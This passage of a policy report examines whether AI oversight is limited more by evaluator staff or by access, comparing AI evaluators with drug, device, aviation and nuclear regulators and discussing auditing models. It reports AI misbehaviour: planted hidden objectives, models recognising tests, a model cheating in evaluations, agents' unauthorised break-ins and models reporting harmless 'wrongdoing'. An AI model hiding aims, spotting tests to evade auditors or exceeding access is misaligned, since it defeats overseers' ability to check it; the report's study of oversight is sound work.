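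*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment of this kind, in which the model had learned from invented documents describing made-up biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Anthropic cited such trials as evidence that its checks for hidden goals work. METR thought Anthropic overstated the strength of this evidence. It was not surprised that human and AI auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviour so broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger. Success on such a target is weak evidence that auditors would notice a rare or carefully concealed aim.

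METR's point about training data matters for comparing the two views because an auditor who can search the data may find the planted documents more directly than through an API. Frontier developers rarely give outside evaluators that data, so a result that depends on it is good evidence of what wider access could achieve but not of what evaluators can do now. A real flaw may also come from rewards during training and leave no document to find.

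An experiment of this type could separate the effects of access and capacity if researchers varied both. They would give equally skilled teams different access to one model, then give teams of different sizes and skills the same access. They would need many teams, because with only a few, one unusually good investigator could decide the result. They would also need several planted flaws, some subtle, and at least one model with no flaw, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

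### Models that anyone can download

Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public in November 2026. Its evaluators face no testing deadline and can publish without the developer's approval, so a lack of thorough evaluations would probably reflect a shortage of people, money or time.

Counting evaluations soon after a release would be a poor measure, though. By the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, one demanding test can occupy a large team for a month, so even a well-staffed group that started the day the Kimi weights appeared might have finished nothing by early December. It would be fairer to compare an open model with a closed one of similar ability six months or a year after release.

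The count would also have to exclude quick benchmark scores, which outsiders can easily produce for almost any model. A thorough evaluation would try hard to draw out dangerous abilities, try to remove the safeguards by retraining, and have experts judge the results. A low count of thorough evaluations might still mean only that evaluators had other priorities. A team with enough staff for only one large project may prefer to evaluate a stronger closed model, particularly if its developer has just offered access that might not last.

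Some costs are higher for open models than for closed ones, because evaluators have to provide the computers and can't rely on free credits from the developer. At $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 32 H100s for a month would cost about $58,000. The British institute could easily pay that, but it would be a large bill for a university group. A shortage of work on open models could therefore reflect a lack of money for computing, even where skilled people are available.

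Access to a model's weights also doesn't give evaluators the training data or the company's records. METR's most consequential question to Anthropic was about pressure on the model's reasoning during training, which METR could not have answered from a downloaded copy of the model. Evaluators of open models also have less influence over the outcome, because a developer that accepts a finding can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

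### The EU AI Office's new powers

Unlike the evaluators above, the EU AI Office can compel access. Before August 2026 it depended on the cooperation of developers of the most advanced models, who sent it information and took part in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues about how they handled risk.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The office gains power to demand information and model access |
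| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman mentions possible recalls of models |
| By mid-October | The office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

The date of the first requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Later dates, such as 29 August, can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

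More than 30 firms, most of those that received letters, had to answer questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and security. These covered how they protect the model from theft by people or by AI, monitor customers' use of it, and handle safety advice from outsiders. The Commission also asked how much access the developers give to outside evaluators. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Skipping them was a sensible way to save effort, though a larger office might have asked everyone anyway to get comparable answers. Christoph had suggested in May that the Commission question every company that signed the Code of Practice.

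The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

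By 12 October the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more answers about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The incidents at issue were OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The new power was therefore useful even to a small team, which could now demand information that the companies had not volunteered.

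By early December, 18 weeks after it gained the right to evaluate models itself, the office had taken no further action with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The safety unit's small staff, about 36 people, may be one reason for the delay, but the law would cause a similar one. Unless its scientific panel issues a formal warning, the office can evaluate a model only after finding the company's information insufficient, so it has to read the replies first. Even a much larger office would face the dispute over whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated this as the central question in October. Bloomberg's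 sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted that because the Act exempts research.

So the first four months are weak evidence for the capacity view. The office's preparations are slightly more informative. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on how to judge outsiders' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts to advise on embedded evaluations. Both suggest that the office expects to need outside help to use its access, though a much larger regulator might want such help too.

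Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions the proposal but regards access as only a first step, because developers still largely decide what counts as "safe", which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena wants a public list of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose their decisions but remain free to make them as they chose. METR did something similar on a small scale when it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each assumption on its checklist and briefly explain the answer. The AI Office could copy that method with its present powers and few extra staff, and developers would risk a fine for a misleading answer.

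If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it should become easier to tell why it has been cautious. If it found the companies' replies inadequate, it would have grounds to demand access to the models and test them. Doing so within weeks, with the help of members of its scientific panel, would suggest that the safety unit's small size is a manageable problem. If it found the replies inadequate but still ordered no evaluation, a shortage of people would become a more likely explanation, as would political reluctance to confront two American companies.

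## Were regulators in other industries short of staff or short of access?

No government has yet eased one limit on AI oversight for several years while holding the others steady. Governments have come closer to doing this in regulating drugs, medical devices, aircraft and nuclear material. These four cases include shortages of both staff and access. They show what happened when governments tried to fix those shortages, but not which kind is more common.

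### Drug approval in the United States

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to submit its clinical and manufacturing data, and the FDA can ask for new trials or refuse to start a review if the application is incomplete. Few AI evaluators have had such access. But the FDA didn't have enough people to read everything it received. Olson (2002) puts the average time for review and approval between 1980 and 1992 at about two and a half years, and AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained about the delay.

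The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees for applications, factories and products already on sale. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, and it could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs and biologics (medicines derived from living sources). The table uses figures from *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

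| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics (FTE) | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff on all other FDA work (FTE) | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Fees as a share of review funds | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |

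These figures probably overstate what the new staff achieved. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that the average approval time fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Part of that fall probably came before the fees had paid for many reviewers. The 1993 medians also count drugs by the year of approval, so they include applications that had waited for years. Still, the FDA nearly doubled its review staff without gaining much new power over companies, and approvals stayed much faster than in the 1980s, which is good evidence that staff had been the binding limit.

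The deadlines applied to the FDA's decisions and not to final approvals, a distinction that *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) emphasises. This was a weakness, because the FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix, which led to another round of review. The share of standard drugs and biologics approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. Over roughly the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from 13 months to 20. An AI institute with a target for the number of tests it finishes could similarly meet it by making the tests shallower.

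The fees also shifted part of the shortage to the FDA's other work. The agency's total staff fell from 9,013 in 1992 to 8,917 in 2000. To collect the fees, the agency had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and it had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress hadn't funded. It therefore cut other work, including inspections of medical device factories. A government that protects an AI testing team's budget while freezing the parent agency's budget could see similar cuts in the agency's other work.

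When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it shortened some deadlines and added new duties, such as meeting companies while they were still developing a drug. The FDA scheduled 1,361 such meetings in fiscal 2001, and a comprehensive one could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time. GAO found that some reviewers skipped training to keep up, and that turnover in most of the scientific occupations involved was higher than at other federal health agencies.

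The main objection to the fees is that they make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates. By 2001 those companies supplied almost half the money for reviews, and they helped set the performance goals, along with patient and consumer groups. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and reviewers could lose their jobs if the fees stopped, so the agency has a reason to keep the companies content.

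It is less clear whether this dependence made drugs more dangerous. For safety reasons, companies withdrew 1.56% of the drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 and 5.34% of those approved between 1997 and 2000. But GAO found a much smaller rise, from 3.10% to 3.47%, when it compared the eight years before the law with the eight years after it. The FDA replied that the longer comparison showed no real increase and that the shorter one rested on very few withdrawals. Some of the withdrawn drugs had side effects too rare for trials to detect, so a slower review might also have missed them.

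BIO (2026), the trade association for biotechnology companies, notes that the FDA's independence was already a concern before the law. Industry supported the fees once it had agreement that they would be reasonable and go entirely to drug reviews, and that the FDA would commit to long-term reform. These terms stop a government from spending the fees on something else, but they protect the companies at least as well as they protect the FDA's independence. Congress has since renewed the programme six times.

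### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices set stricter rules for products such as implants. Makers of riskier devices need a certificate from a "notified body", a government-approved certifier that is usually a private company. The AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems. A notified body can inspect a manufacturer's factory and technical files, and a manufacturer that refuses gets no certificate. But every notified body had to requalify under the new regulation, and few had done so by the time manufacturers needed them.

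The table's figures for the number of bodies up to 2023 come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the bodies' trade association. The other figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the European Commission. Applications and certificates are running totals.

| | Approved bodies | Applications | Certificates |
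|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 25 (in 2021) | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 (in 2022) | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 (in 2023) | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

By October 2022 the notified bodies had issued only about one certificate for every four applications. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* says they were under pressure to do far more assessments than their resources allowed. Most certificates issued under the old rules would have expired by May 2024, so hospitals could have lost devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if their manufacturers applied by May 2024.

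More staff at the notified bodies would not have removed all of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reported in 2025 that manufacturers accounted for 58% of assessment time and notified bodies for 42%. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. Manufacturers also put off applying. The largest jump in applications between two surveys, 5,563 in four months, came in the first half of 2024, around the deadline for using the extension.

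The bodies cited incomplete files 131 times as a reason for refusing applications, and a lack of their own resources only 30 times. That comparison understates the shortage, because an overloaded body can leave an application in a queue without refusing it, and chasing missing documents also takes up assessors' time. Both problems involved preparing and examining evidence. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to hand over what the bodies asked for, so stronger access rights would have helped little.

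There were 18 bodies in 2020 and nearly three times as many by early 2026. They issued about 5,800 certificates in the year to February 2026, up from 5,200 the year before. Even so, about half of the bodies that had certified both a product and its maker's quality system said the process took 13 to 18 months, and most of the rest said it took longer. Counting the new bodies also overstates the capacity they add. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

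RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges because of the rules' complexity. Some of those products may have been unsafe or little used, so the figure doesn't measure the harm to patients. But it shows that a government can't set demanding rules and assume there will be enough assessors in time.

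### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. It had the legal power to examine the design and to refuse certification, so its formal access appeared ample.

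Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf, which helps its limited workforce cover more work and draws on people who know the product. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

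The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found that several important facts never reached the FAA officials who needed them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test. No rule required Boeing to report it, and the committee found no evidence that any of these employees told the agency.

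Boeing also played down how new the software was. In 2013 its staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA allowed Boeing to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

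The FAA had weaknesses of its own. The transport department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the agency hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. World of Aviation reported that the inspector general also criticised the limited resources of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, which had 47 employees. The House committee found that the FAA's offices shared information poorly and that the agency asked Boeing too few questions about training and technical design. The FAA had also failed to train its engineers adequately to supervise delegated work, as the inspector general had warned in 2012.

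Sometimes the FAA had both the information and the expertise, and its managers still sided with Boeing. They overruled their own specialists about rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Neither issue caused the MAX crashes, but both cases show that extra engineers may achieve little if managers can overrule them.

The two shortages are hard to separate here because one helped cause the other. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's employees partly because it had too few staff, and it then relied on them for evidence. These employees were also under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". With more engineers, the FAA could have kept the review of MCAS inside the agency and asked harder questions. Requiring Boeing to disclose the simulator result would have cost much less and might have prompted the same questions.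 Outside reviewers of AI companies also risk never seeing a damaging test result, and METR's checklist for Anthropic partly addresses that risk.

In 2020 Congress limited how far manufacturers could certify their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers, as Brundage and colleagues note. The FAA's relationship with Boeing was slow to change. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was re-examining the grounded aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. The audit covered production, not design approval, so it doesn't show that the limits on self-certification failed. But it does suggest that the FAA still couldn't fully use its powers over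 Boeing.

### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to declare all its nuclear material. Before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to count and measure the fuel Iraq had declared. In November 1990 they found all of it in place.

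Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared facilities, so competent inspectors could still miss the programme, and sending twice as many to count the same fuel would not have revealed it.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution in April 1991 allowed inspectors to visit sites that Iraq hadn't declared. In late June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. On 7 July, Iraq admitted that it had pursued several methods of enrichment. This is the clearest of the four cases for the access view, because within weeks inspectors found activity that had gone undetected through years of routine visits.

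The inspectors had wider access, but governments also gave them intelligence about where to look and lent them weapons specialists who could recognise the equipment. Before the war, the IAEA could already request special inspections, but it had never used this right to visit an undeclared site. To do so, it would have needed evidence that something was missing and the will to confront a member state. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began preparing to take weapons-grade uranium from its declared fuel between inspections. More frequent routine visits would have helped against that plan.

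In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare much more of their nuclear work, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take samples from surfaces and soil, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary.

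Lack of access had already limited what skilled inspectors could learn in North Korea. In 1992 IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the country and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The inspectors knew which two waste sites they needed to see, and the IAEA demanded access in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The closest parallel in AI would be evaluators who detect an undisclosed internal model from chip records but have no right to examine it.

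### Where AI differs

AI models change much faster than aircraft, drugs or medical devices. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. If certifying an AI model took 13 to 18 months, as it often does for a medical device, OpenAI at its 2026 pace would replace its flagship six to nine times before the certificate arrived. Hiring reviewers to shorten the queue would help less with AI than it did with drugs, unless the reviewers could also reuse work from one model to the next.

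AI regulators also have far fewer companies to oversee. European notified bodies have received almost 33,000 applications, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A fairly small team can cover the whole industry at a basic level, even though the staffing ratios that Stein and colleagues took from aviation and medical devices imply hundreds of people. But having few companies makes the Boeing problem more likely, because an official takes a bigger political risk by antagonising one of seven important developers than by rejecting one of thousands of device makers.

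The FDA could recruit from established professions. A typical meeting with a drug company involved doctors, chemists, microbiologists, pharmacologists, toxicologists and statisticians, all trained in methods that other scientists had tested for decades. The IAEA could weigh and analyse nuclear material. Stein and colleagues write that methods for adversarial tests of AI, security audits and studies of its wider effects are not standardised, although simple benchmarks are more settled. Doubling the number of AI evaluators may therefore improve oversight less than doubling the number of drug reviewers did. Better access could help researchers develop these methods, because they need to study the most capable models to find out which tests work.

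AI oversight bodies differ from regulators in other industries most in their legal powers. The FDA, the FAA and Europe's notified bodies can keep a new product off the market by withholding approval. The British and American AI institutes can't, and the EU AI Office can restrict a model but doesn't approve each one before release. Staff shortages at the FDA therefore delayed drugs, while a shortage at an AI institute usually means a model launches on time with less testing. Drug companies supported fees for more reviewers because delays cost them sales, but an AI developer that can launch without approval has much less reason to pay.

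## Can pay reform, private auditors or automation close the gap?

American agencies can already pay AI experts more than the ordinary federal scale, which stops at $195,200. With approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, they can add a bonus of up to 50%, though total pay is capped at $250,600. OPM could also approve "critical position pay" for some AI jobs, which can exceed that cap. The America First Policy Institute recommends wider use of these powers. It also puts the median software engineer's pay in the AI industry above $500,000, so even with the full bonus, most evaluators would earn about half of what they could elsewhere.

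None of this needs a new law, so an agency could start within months, but it would have to pay the bonuses from its own budget. CAISSI's $10 million would cover 51 people at the ordinary maximum but only 39 at $250,600. A smaller, more experienced team might be worth having for the hardest tests, but it would get through fewer of the routine ones.

The institute also suggests copying a Pentagon programme that hires a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal procedures and pays them more than comparable staff. The head of an agency or its chief AI officer could hire up to 20 AI experts this way, which would be a big addition to CAISI's few dozen people. At $500,000 each, 20 experts would cost $10 million, CAISI's whole appropriation, so Congress would have to pass the hiring power and the money together.

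New rules to speed up hiring would probably help less. OPM already lets agencies skip most of the usual ranking procedures for technical AI jobs until 2028, and the institute thinks attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them. Even the faster federal routes often take three to six months.

There is some evidence that many technologists would accept government pay. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, though most of them have presumably never tested a frontier model, and expressing interest did not commit them to taking a job. Still, large agencies are due to get teams of 30 to 40 fellows, and one team might double CAISI's technical staff. The centre would then have too few experienced people to train them, and many fellows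 would leave soon after becoming useful.

### Borrowed experts and a reserve for emergencies

Universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and split the cost with it. Borrowing professors would add to the number of people who evaluate AI, but borrowing staff from METR would not, because they already do that work. The act excludes private companies, where most people with frontier AI experience work.

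The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company employees, which the institute wants to extend to AI jobs across the government. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would know a lot about how models fail. But federal criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that directly affects their employer's finances. The engineer therefore couldn't test OpenAI's models, and testing a close rival's might raise the same problem. The engineer would be more useful building test software and teaching permanent staff.

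A reserve would consist of specialists who keep their ordinary jobs and join the government for short periods, mainly in a crisis. They could be hired under an existing legal category, the "special government employee", which lets them work up to 130 days a year and keep drawing a salary from an outside employer. The main benefit is that the agency can deal with contracts, ethics rules and security clearances beforehand. A secret-level clearance usually takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year. If AI agents attacked the electricity grid next week, an expert without a clearance probably couldn't read the classified evidence until the emergency was over. Reservists would also need to train together, because people from different employers won't otherwise know who gives the orders.

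A reserve would do very little for routine testing. If 100 reservists each served ten days a year, they would supply about four person-years, enough for one thorough test of one model in the worked example above. They could legally serve much longer, but few employers would accept losing a top engineer for half the year.

The conflict-of-interest rules would also cause the most trouble in the most important crises. If one developer's model caused the emergency, that developer's engineers would know the model best, but the rules could keep them off the response team, and the developer would want them at work anyway. A reserve would therefore need many academics and non-profit staff.

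The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot reserve, to cover pay and clearances. The defence secretary could start a smaller one without waiting for Congress. A military reserve would put military needs first. CAISI knows the field better, but it is small and has little experience of emergencies.

Agencies could also sign contracts in advance with firms that employ suitable experts, as FEMA, the federal disaster agency, does for some of its supplies. Setting up the contract takes months, but an agency can then place an order within weeks. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal staff mostly don't apply to contractors' employees, which makes recruitment easier but independence harder to guarantee. The agency would still need its own experts to judge the contractor's work.

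### Private auditors under public supervision

Private audit firms can pay market salaries, so they avoid the government's pay problem, but it is difficult to ensure that their work is good. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Everyone who qualified would know the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical work on an audit, which would let them learn the job.

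The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a private non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it supervise people in a well-paid industry. It would inspect audits, fine firms for serious violations and take away their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second team the same access and having it repeat the work. If the two teams disagree, either one of them made a mistake or the method is unreliable.

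Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. They would also reserve many seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

All this would at first make the shortage of evaluators worse. If the supervisor repeated one audit in five at full depth, it would increase the labour the industry needs by a fifth, and its inspectors would come from the same few hundred people. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than qualified firms can supply encourages corner-cutting. They therefore want someone to publish figures at least every quarter on how many auditors there are and how good their work is, so governments know how much they can require.

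The United States may soon provide an early test of private auditing. In September 2026 the Trump administration and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

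Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract but not to train anyone. If each company wanted a team of six, like the one Apollo has at OpenAI, they would need 36 people in total. Some companies will probably turn to large professional firms, which have the people but less experience with frontier models. Stan gives January dates for the companies' control standards, so the auditors may have to start before they know which standard to audit against. The accord isn't binding, so a company that misses the deadline or hires a weak auditor faces mainly embarrassment.

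### Which tests should stay with the government?

Stein and colleagues would keep public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive tests. They first ask how "critical" an audit is, considering both the risk factors on which they scored industries and whether the auditor would see dangerous information. For highly critical audits, they think the auditor's independence matters most. For the rest, they ask who already has the staff, skills and access to do the job efficiently.

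A white-box test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon rates high on every criterion, so a public body should take part directly. A check of whether managers signed the right forms before a launch is much less critical, and private firms already do similar work in other industries. Stein and colleagues expect private firms to take on a larger share of the work if the number of developers and models rises.

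This division gives the hardest tests to the employers least able to pay for the people who can do them. The British institute could take on much of the work now, but CAISSI would need more money to do so. Brundage and colleagues see private auditing partly as a way to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical skill.

Public testers aren't necessarily independent either, as CAISI's informal reporting to the White House suggests. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the problem goes beyond CAISI, because two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to offer neutral technical judgement. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

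The federation proposes the clearinghouse described earlier, which would let the government supervise private auditors without running the tests itself. Because the clearinghouse would choose each company's auditor, companies couldn't pick the most lenient accredited firm, as they still could under accreditation alone.

Neutral assignment, however, requires several qualified firms. If Apollo were the only firm with deep experience of testing for deception, the clearinghouse would have to send Apollo every time or settle for a less experienced firm. The plan includes money to help new firms enter the market, but they would need years to catch up. Congress would also have to create the clearinghouse.

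### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues fear that competition for such contracts could turn audits into rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let developers keep paying their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The bill would outlaw a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators could still worry about losing next year's contract over a harsh one, which is the more likely problem.

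Stein and colleagues cite a study of auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. This is encouraging for the clearinghouse plan, but AI audits are harder to check than smoke measurements because two honest teams may get different results from the same model. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign, whereas AI auditors are in short supply.

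Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate audit. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the policy limit caps the insurer's losses however large the damage. Brundage and colleagues also mention payments from big business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend a single model because there is little evidence about which works best.

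A company can't reduce a compulsory levy by threatening to change auditors. The levy could also be very small. The table compares the cost of auditing seven developers, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, with the round figure of $100 billion used earlier for industry revenue.

| What the levy would pay for | Yearly cost | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One AAL-1 audit of each developer | $2.1–4.2 million | 0.002–0.004% |
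| One AAL-2 audit of each developer | $7 million or more | 0.007% or more |
| AAL-3 auditing of each, at an assumed $5 million | $35 million | 0.035% |
| A testing centre with ten times CAISSI's budget | $100 million | 0.1% |

Even the levy in the last row would cost the industry only one dollar in every thousand. If Congress imposed it tomorrow, the regulator would almost certainly run out of qualified people to hire long before it ran out of money. Stein and colleagues prefer a mixture of industry fees and public money. This would also make a regulator less dependent on the companies it oversees. Such dependence is the main complaint about the American drug fees.

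### AI agents that test other models

Automation could ease the staff shortage without more hiring. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, for example one in which an employee's AI assistant discovers fraud. An auditor model then talks to the model being tested over many turns, playing the user and simulating the assistant's tools. It can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

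In its first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions, which produced far more conversations than a small team could hold by hand. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting clean water into the sea, a case that a human tester might never have thought to check.

Finding a carefully hidden aim is harder. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave an investigating agent the model with planted biases from the hidden-objectives experiment described earlier. The agent worked out the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations. METR considered this model fairly easy to catch. The results suggest that an automated search can usefully widen an audit, but that finding nothing is poor evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Agents have presumably improved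 a lot since then.

Designing tests has been harder to automate than running them. METR, for example, got nothing useful from models asked to devise new evaluations. Automation also suits some jobs that people do badly, such as checking a product every hour. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, a project that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public connection. An auditor could use it to learn that a developer had altered a model without announcing it.

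Automation can save staff time but increase computing costs. The table is based on the long agent test priced earlier, with the illustrative assumptions that an AI auditor does three-quarters of the staff's work and that running the auditor and judge costs as much as the target's main runs.

| | People do the work | AI auditor does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's fees, with set-up trials | $27,000 | $27,000 |
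| Auditor and judge models' fees | None | $20,800 |
| Virtual computers | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Staff | $22,500 (6 weeks' work) | $5,600 (1.5 weeks' work) |
| Total | About $53,100 | About $57,000 |

The total hardly changes, but the test takes a quarter of the staff time. That would help CAISSI greatly, because it has more money for ordinary agent tests than people to run them, but it could hurt an overseer short of compute. The institute in the earlier worked example had enough staff for 4.5 tests a year and enough compute for 3. If automation halved the labour each test required but raised the compute by half, the institute would have enough staff for 9 tests but enough compute for only 2, so it would finish 2 tests a year instead of 3.

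A more basic problem is that models can recognise a test, for example when an invented company's emails are oddly convenient. Petri 2.0, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added a check that flags unrealistic messages and has the auditor model rewrite them. This helps with clumsy scenarios, but as the target model gets better at spotting fakes, the auditor has to make more convincing ones, and neither the auditor nor the judge model can verify that the target took the scenario as real.

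People still have to decide what counts as a failure. The judge model may score a transcript as dangerous when the target was playing along with an obvious fiction, or miss a serious lie because it made the same mistake as the target. If the same company trained both models, they may well share blind spots. It would have been risky, for example, to let a judge model decide how METR should treat the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

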